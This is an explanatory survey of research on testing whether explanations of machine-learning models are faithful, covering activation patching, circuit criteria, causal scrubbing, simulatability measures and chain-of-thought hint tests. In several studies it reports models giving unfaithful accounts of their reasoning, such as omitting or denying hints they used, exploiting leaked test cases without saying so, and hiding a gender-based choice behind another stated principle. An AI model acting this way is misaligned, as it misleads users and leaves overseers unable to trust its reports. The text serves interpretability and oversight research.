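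### When methods disagree

Because there is no decisive test, many people run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

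The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these. The simplest, feature agreement, counts the features that appear in both methods' top k lists and divides by k. If two methods share three of their top five, the score is 0.6. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists.

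Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure of agreement. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

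Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often compute different quantities, so disagreement is to be expected. Suppose a triage model adds a fixed amount of urgency for anyone over 75. For an 81-year-old patient, the gradient for age is zero, because a slightly different age would not change the output. Replacing his age with the average of 50 changes the output a great deal. The gradient method therefore scores age as irrelevant and the replacement method scores it as decisive, and each is correct about what it measures. Before interpreting a disagreement, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same replacement for a missing feature. Agreement also calls for caution, because two methods with the same flaw may agree perfectly.

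### Replacing parts of the network

Some explanations name parts of the network instead of words. Researchers test these by ablation, which means running the model on an ordinary input while overwriting one part's activation. They can replace it with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input. Activation patching usually means the last option. The researcher saves the part's activation from a run on a second input, then substitutes it during a run on the first. If the output moves towards the answer for the second input, that part carried some of the difference between the two inputs.

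The best-known example is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

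Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. GPT-2 small has 144 of these units, which move information from one token to another. Setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's usual output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task.

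The resulting circuit, the set of parts they identified as responsible, contained 26 heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. But knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the score difference by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

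This makes a failed ablation hard to interpret, and a 2026 study met the same difficulty. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeated the patching on GPT-2 small and again found the three main name movers. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and picked out fifteen features that each responded strongly to a particular name. With all fifteen removed, the model still answered 98% of the test sentences correctly. Either the features mattered little or the rest of the activation was enough. The study is a small preprint by one researcher, but it shows that a feature can respond reliably to a name without being necessary for getting the name right.

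*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on the features of sparse autoencoders. SHAP scores a feature by its average contribution across many combinations of features. Most of the links between SHAP's rankings and the measured effects disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The study suggests that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect. Finding no effect from a deletion is therefore poor evidence that no feature carries the behaviour.

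### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average score difference when every head outside C is knocked out.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads alone achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model has two identical circuits running side by side, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Each is faithful on its own, but an explanation that described only one would miss half the mechanism. Completeness tests for this by removing the same heads from the circuit C and the model M. For every set K of heads in C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If C is only the first of the two circuits and K is all of it, C has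 nothing left while M still works because of the second, so the difference is large.

Minimality guards against including unnecessary heads in the circuit. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K such that, once K is removed, also removing v clearly changes F. Removing K first matters because a backup head may show an effect only after the main heads are gone.

The circuit did well on minimality, with every head contributing at least 1% of the original score difference in some setting. Its completeness result depended on which sets K the researchers tested, since there are too many to try them all. Random sets and whole families of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added one head at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit and the model therefore behave very differently when some sets of heads are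 removed from both.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with no backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, no larger than the full circuit's, but random knockouts quickly showed that it was incomplete. A developer who reported only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the full circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Knocking out everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter but not what they do. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing to test both. It works as follows:

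1. Write the explanation as a diagram that states which parts of the network matter and what each one computes from the input.
2. For each part, work out which inputs the explanation treats as interchangeable. If a head reports only the position of the repeated name, any two sentences with the repeated name in the same position should give it equivalent activations.
3. Run the model on an input, but replace each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen interchangeable input. Parts that the explanation calls irrelevant can take their activations from any input at all.
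4. Repeat this many times and compare the model's average performance with its normal performance.

If the explanation is right, the swaps discard only information the model was not using, so performance should stay about the same. A large drop means that some part was carrying information the explanation left out.

Wang and colleagues made a similar swap on a small scale. They claimed that certain early heads pass on the position of the repeated name and not the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of disabling the next stage of the circuit. When they changed the position, it was at least 88%. This is good evidence about what those heads do, and deleting them could not have provided it.

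A poor explanation can pass causal scrubbing. For example, the explanation "every part uses the whole input" passes trivially because it allows swaps only between identical inputs. An explanation's errors can also cancel out in the average. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as how much performance it preserves.

### How the score depends on the replacement

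By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits and no common way to compare them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, built a shared set of tasks for four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a score difference like the one Wang and colleagues used, N is the whole network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If m is 4 for the network, 1 with everything ablated and 3.4 for the circuit, then f = (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8.

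Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithful" for two goals. Some wanted the parts that help the model perform a task. Others wanted every part with a strong effect, including parts that hurt performance, such as two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score for the right name. Leaving out those two heads improves a circuit's performance on the task but makes it a less accurate description of the model. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each calculated over circuits containing from 0.1% to all of the network's connections. One rewards high f, and the other measures the distance between f and 1, so 0 is best.

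The choice of replacement made a large difference to the second score. One popular method uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits it found using activations from a matched alternative sentence scored 0.03, while those it found using average activations scored 0.29. Random circuits scored 0.75.

Matched sentences may score better on GPT-2 without finding truer circuits, because the benchmark also uses matched sentences to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this to favor matched sentences. They included one small model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the answer directly. On that model, average activations did slightly better than matched sentences (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it does not support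 the ranking from GPT-2.

More fundamentally, the score also depends on the replacement because the replacement partly defines what is being tested. If the alternative sentence swaps a name for a random one, the test identifies parts that favor the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. A circuit score therefore needs to be reported with the replacement used, just as a deletion score needs to be reported with the length of the highlight.

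The benchmark's other half tests claims about what a part represents. Suppose a network adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1, and a researcher claims to have found where it stores the carry. She replaces the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If she is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. When a method trained to find the carry chose what to replace in Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer. The same method reached 99% for a simpler claim, about where the model stores its answer to a multiple-choice science question. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's own units.

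*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition, held later in 2025, to improve on these results. Researchers found better circuits by combining several methods and dropping parts whose effect varied from one input to another. They improved claims about what a part represents by translating activations in more flexible, non-linear ways. However, a flexible enough translation may find a match to an algorithm that the network does not use.

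### Several explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues found rival circuits and algorithms in their XOR network, and the algorithms passed a swap test like the one for the carry. The completeness criterion helps with some of this ambiguity. If a network contains two parallel circuits, either one is faithful, but only the two together are complete. Completeness doesn't help when two descriptions apply to the same parts, because removing a part shows whether it matters but not which description of it is right.

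Researchers can sometimes separate rival explanations by predicting behaviour on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. This approach would fail for the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs and the rival explanations agree on all of them.

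## Predicting the model's answers on changed inputs

The extra sentence about Mary tested Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small because the account implied that the sentence would cause errors. Explanations in ordinary words also have implications that can be tested. The technician in the clinic tested one when she changed the 81-year-old's age, because a ranking based on age should have changed too.

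Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict the model's outputs on changed versions of an input. In its full form, the test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees the question and answer without the explanation and predicts how the model will answer a related question.
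3. The observer makes the prediction again with the explanation.
4. The researcher runs the model on the related question to get its actual answer.
5. After many such questions, the researcher compares the observer's accuracy with and without explanations.

An observer asked to predict the model's answer to the original question could read it off the explanation, a problem that *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) called leakage. Using a related question prevents this.

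### Plausible explanations with wrong implications

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write in their own words. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually accurate, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

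For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes/no questions. Human annotators judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", while "Omnivores can eat meat" implies no answer. The researchers discarded the roughly four in ten questions that had no implied answer. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer.

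Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, on questions where random guessing would be right half the time. Chains of thought were no more precise than justifications written after the answer, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to be. To check the method, they made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the test can detect explanations that are badly wrong.

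People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Across four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only about 0.02. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters does not account for the result. However, each explanation's precision was measured on only a handful of questions, which would weaken any correlation. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make them more predictive.

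These experiments left out the second step of the test. Without predictions made from the answer alone, a precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation contributed. An observer who assumed the model would repeat its original answer might also have been right much of the time.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison, following Hase and colleagues. Their measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

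NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 1/3. The observer's error rate fell from 30% to 20%, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. The same ten-point rise from 0.90 would give an NSG of 1, the maximum. A score of 0 means explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

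Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers. Explanations improved the observers' average accuracy in predicting the answers of every model tested, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table gives results for five of the models, including the share of "highly misleading" explanations, those that left all five observers with the wrong prediction.

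| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score, 36.5%. Giving two of the large models more time to reason made little difference. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user were more predictive than chains of thought, perhaps because the chains of thought were over five times as long and the relevant reasons were harder to find.

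The average also hides large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means observers predicted its answers less accurately with its explanations than without them.

One dilemma involved a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. An observer who read this explanation would predict the same choice with the men and women swapped. In the swapped version GPT-5.2 swerved, so the men died both times. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

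This example suggests a model concealing a social bias, but the other results do not show a general pattern of that kind. In the income prediction task, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer task, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to a task.

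The label "highly misleading" is also slightly too strong. It covers every case in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, including cases where they would have been wrong without it. Some failures come from inconsistent answers, since a model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest NSG each could have reached. The estimate for Qwen 3 32B was 78%, and its actual score was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

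### Where the gain comes from

A positive NSG shows that explanations helped the observers, but they may have helped by correcting the observers' habit of assuming that a changed input means a changed answer. Without explanations, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 20%. A warning that most edits don't change the answer might have achieved some of the same improvement.

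The gain was also smaller for better observers. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the formula, they removed about 34% of Qwen's errors and 23% of Gemini's. NSG therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer, so scores from studies with different observers are not directly comparable.

To test whether a model's own explanation is more useful than another model's, Mayne and colleagues replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

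Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. The advantage was consistent, but the replacements still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the observers learned was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. In an online summary, Mayne and colleagues note that the remaining advantage need not come from a model inspecting its own reasoning, because the model may have learned general facts about its own behaviour during training.

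### Choosing the changed inputs

The score depends heavily on which related questions the researcher uses. Mayne and colleagues argue that earlier tests chose these questions poorly in three ways. Some tests changed only one feature at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how features combine. For example, a model might treat chest pain as serious only in older patients, and no single change would show whether its explanation conveyed this.

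Other tests produced incoherent inputs. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) used a program to insert text that changed a model's prediction without appearing in its explanation. Mayne and colleagues object that such insertions tend to make the text unrealistic. They also had a language model edit inputs, and on the breast cancer data its edits produced medically inconsistent patients.

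A question can also be so far from the original that predicting the model's answer requires knowledge the explanation doesn't supply. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea and a dollar bill weigh the same, an observer needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong prediction would not mean that the explanation was unfaithful. Chen and colleagues had faced the same difficulty and told their annotators to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believed in each case would have taken too long.

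Mayne and colleagues instead took both inputs from real data, pairing each record of a patient, employee or customer with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This makes the changes realistic, but the method suits tables of data much better than conversation. They show that it can be extended to questions in prose by having a language model write the changes.

The test is even harder to apply to long answers, because an observer could understand the model well without predicting its exact words. For example, if a model explains that it includes named people and places in its summaries, many different summaries would fit that explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to tasks like summarization, but Mayne and colleagues still regard free text as an open problem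 for NSG.

### Human observers

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth ran the test with 28 people and two language-model judges, one stronger than the other. They took general-knowledge questions from the same collection as Chen and colleagues and compared seven ways of changing them. Three language models each wrote one set of changed questions. The other four sets came from specific edits, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key term for a related one, or adding a relevant fact.

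People predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. This is an NSG of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. The explanations raised participants' average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The result varied with the type of question. Adding a relevant fact gave the largest improvement, from 76% to 82%. On questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. With only 100 questions of each type, differences this small may be due to chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample limits what they can conclude about small effects.

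Participants also wrote down their reasoning. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work to be dangerous.

Explanations improved the language-model judges' accuracy far more than people's. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, which let the judges decide that an answer could not be inferred. If a judge declines less often once it has an explanation, its score can rise even if it gets no better at the predictions it was already making.

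The judge's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had followed strict rules about logical implication. A language model may be a poor substitute for people who predict more freely. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that explanations contain usable information, but human readers may not get the same benefit.

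### Explaining unexpected behaviour with experiments

All of these studies start with questions that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause beforehand. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds such behaviour and experiments on it. It works in four steps:

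1. Sample. The system runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, which stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs between 5 and 15 of these experiments.
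4. Verify. A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked the open model Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it appeared in only 1 of 30.

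| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The experiments support the explanation that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range and neglected the arithmetic, and they rule out the surrounding script as the cause. But the investigator also used the last row to reject the hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured results of the edits as correct answers for scoring.

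To turn these results into a test, they wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped edits with results in between, because random variation could put those on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. The false claims are reasonably difficult, since each describes an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

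Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce on a second attempt. This left 1,294 of the original 4,433 claims about Gemma. An investigation for the test set cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model.

They also ran the system on Qwen 3 8B, which writes a chain of thought. When a user asked Qwen to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The stated reason was plausible, but the show's position in the list mattered far more.

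### No uplift from three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to evaluate three tools that translate a model's activations into readable text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists their active features with short labels. The observer was another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and a claim, could use one tool up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A second version of the observer did the same task without a tool.

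Each score below is the chance that the observer gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim about Gemma than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Observer | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
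| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result for Qwen 3 8B, with and without a chain of thought, and for the full set of claims before filtering. Allowing more uses of the tools did not help, nor did an overnight run in which another model tried to improve the instructions and settings. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

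The tools did influence the observers' estimates. In one case, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. The observer was judging the claim that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change this recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that can and cannot generate text, so the observer lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

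In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the observer had leaned towards the right answer.

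The tools generally made observers more likely to predict no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the observer received a description that stated the connection for only three. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the observer could learn from the conversation.

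Earlier studies found that such tools help people and AI systems uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these quirks are easier to find because they show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so seeing that the model represents it does not show that it affects the behaviour.

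A defender could reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For each behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that it is often easy to think of possible causes and harder to choose between them.

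### Training models on the same claims

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge claims about themselves. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to match the measured answer. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen 3 8B and about 40,000 for Qwen 3.5 397B. The larger model had investigated itself, so it could not have been only learning a stronger investigator's judgement.

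Both models became much better at judging claims they had not seen, including claims about conversations from a different source. They scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. Both also improved at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had not targeted such hints. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely. When the hint was the user's own opinion, it identified only 11% of the cases in which the hint had affected its answer.

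The training did not appear to depend on self-knowledge. When Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same claims about one of the two models, they predicted that model's behaviour about equally well. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' evidence for privileged access, but Karvonen and colleagues measured yes/no predictions after training, while Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models without special training.

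Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations did not help observers predict any better than they could from the conversation alone. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific edits and were often wrong about their effects. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because they studied choices between two answers based on a short list of features. A model can describe how it weighs age and blood pressure more easily than why it misread a particular script. If they are right, an NSG measured on patient records does not show how much to trust a chatbot's account of its own mistakes.

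### Limits of the test

Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy. Anyone with access to Gemma can rename two parameters and see whether that fixes its error, so no explanation is needed. Explanations matter most where no such check exists, for instance in deciding whether a model behaved well because it had privately recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a tool fails when we can check its output, we have less reason to trust it when we can't. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two kinds of case are. The paper's claims cover only causes that an edit to the prompt can isolate, and a model's unspoken recognition of a test may leave clearer traces in its activations than the influence of a parameter name does.

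They also let the tools read activations but not change them. An observer that could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and one that could change activations would come close to doing so. The results therefore don't cover activation patching or other interventions.

The highest score an observer could reach without running the edits is also unknown. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict from a conversation and a set of activations. Karvonen and colleagues used the model with a chain of thought to check whether the claims were too easy for the tools to make a difference. They kept only the claims on which the observer had been unsure, and the tools still did not help. The missing connections may exist only in the model's weights, or they may be in the activations in a form these tools do not detect.

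## Planting a known cause and seeing whether the explanation names it

CHIVE needed up to 15 experiments to trace one odd answer to its cause, and the explanation it wrote could still be wrong. Researchers can avoid that work by planting a known cause, either by adding a hint to the prompt or by training a model to behave in an unusual way. They then check whether an explanation reports what they planted. But a planted cause may be easier or harder to detect than a natural one, so a method that scores well on planted causes may not do as well on natural ones.

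### Hints in the prompt

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give an example built on a post from an online forum. A woman has eaten the last doughnut, although her husband had said he was going to have it in the morning. The model has to answer yes or no to whether this was really a big deal. The test takes four steps:

1. Ask the question on its own. The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers "yes".
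2. Ask it again with one extra line, in which the user says that they think the answer is no. The model now answers "no".
3. Compare the answers. Only the extra line changed, so it is the likely cause of the switch.
4. Read the second chain of thought to see whether it gives the user's opinion as a reason.

In this case, the model mentions in passing in its chain of thought that the user thinks the answer is no. It then gives a different reason for the same answer, saying that eating the doughnut was minor, perhaps rude, but probably not immoral. Hase and Potts count this as a failure to acknowledge the hint. Young's three scoring methods gave conflicting results on similar cases.

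Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In Hase and Potts's summary, models interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach a conclusion that already seemed settled. The philosophical paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that chains of thought often misstate a model's reasons.

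In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted changes in the model's chain of thought and kept the question the same. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on the written steps.

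Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave the model the same amount of text to process but no content. This did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the chain of thought made little difference, which suggests that the original choice of words did not contain hidden information that was useful to the model.

How much the reasoning mattered varied by task. Compared with answering directly, reasoning first changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks, possibly because they didn't need it. These results come from models that typically wrote about four sentences before answering. The tests also measure something different from hint tests, since a chain of thought can affect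 the answer and still leave out a hint.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. Anthropic researchers tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues cite that study for cases in which models exploited information they received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a coding problem, without disclosing it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints that they used in their answers.

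In a more recent study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to twelve open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases, because models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their answers.

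The type of hint mattered too. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was one that Young classes as unethical, they acknowledged it only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. The share of cases with this reasoning-only acknowledgment ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The 11.8% figure needs some caution because Young's other study showed that such shares depend on the scoring method.

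### Objections to hint tests

A hint test can use only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer, because a model that knows the right answer and keeps to it provides no evidence about its honesty. As models improve, fewer questions may be usable, and those may be mainly the hardest ones. How soon this becomes a problem depends partly on the hints. In Hase and Potts' experiments, one set of six hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions 35% of the time, and another set of six changed them 16% of the time. Researchers can therefore write stronger hints for stronger models, although stronger hints may be less like ordinary prompts.

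A chain of thought can also leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest of the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such a chain of thought can be faithful. Suppose a model rules out two of the four options in a chemistry question by calculation, but can't decide between the others until it reads that a professor favours C. If its chain of thought includes the calculation but not the professor's opinion, it accurately reports one cause of the answer and omits another.

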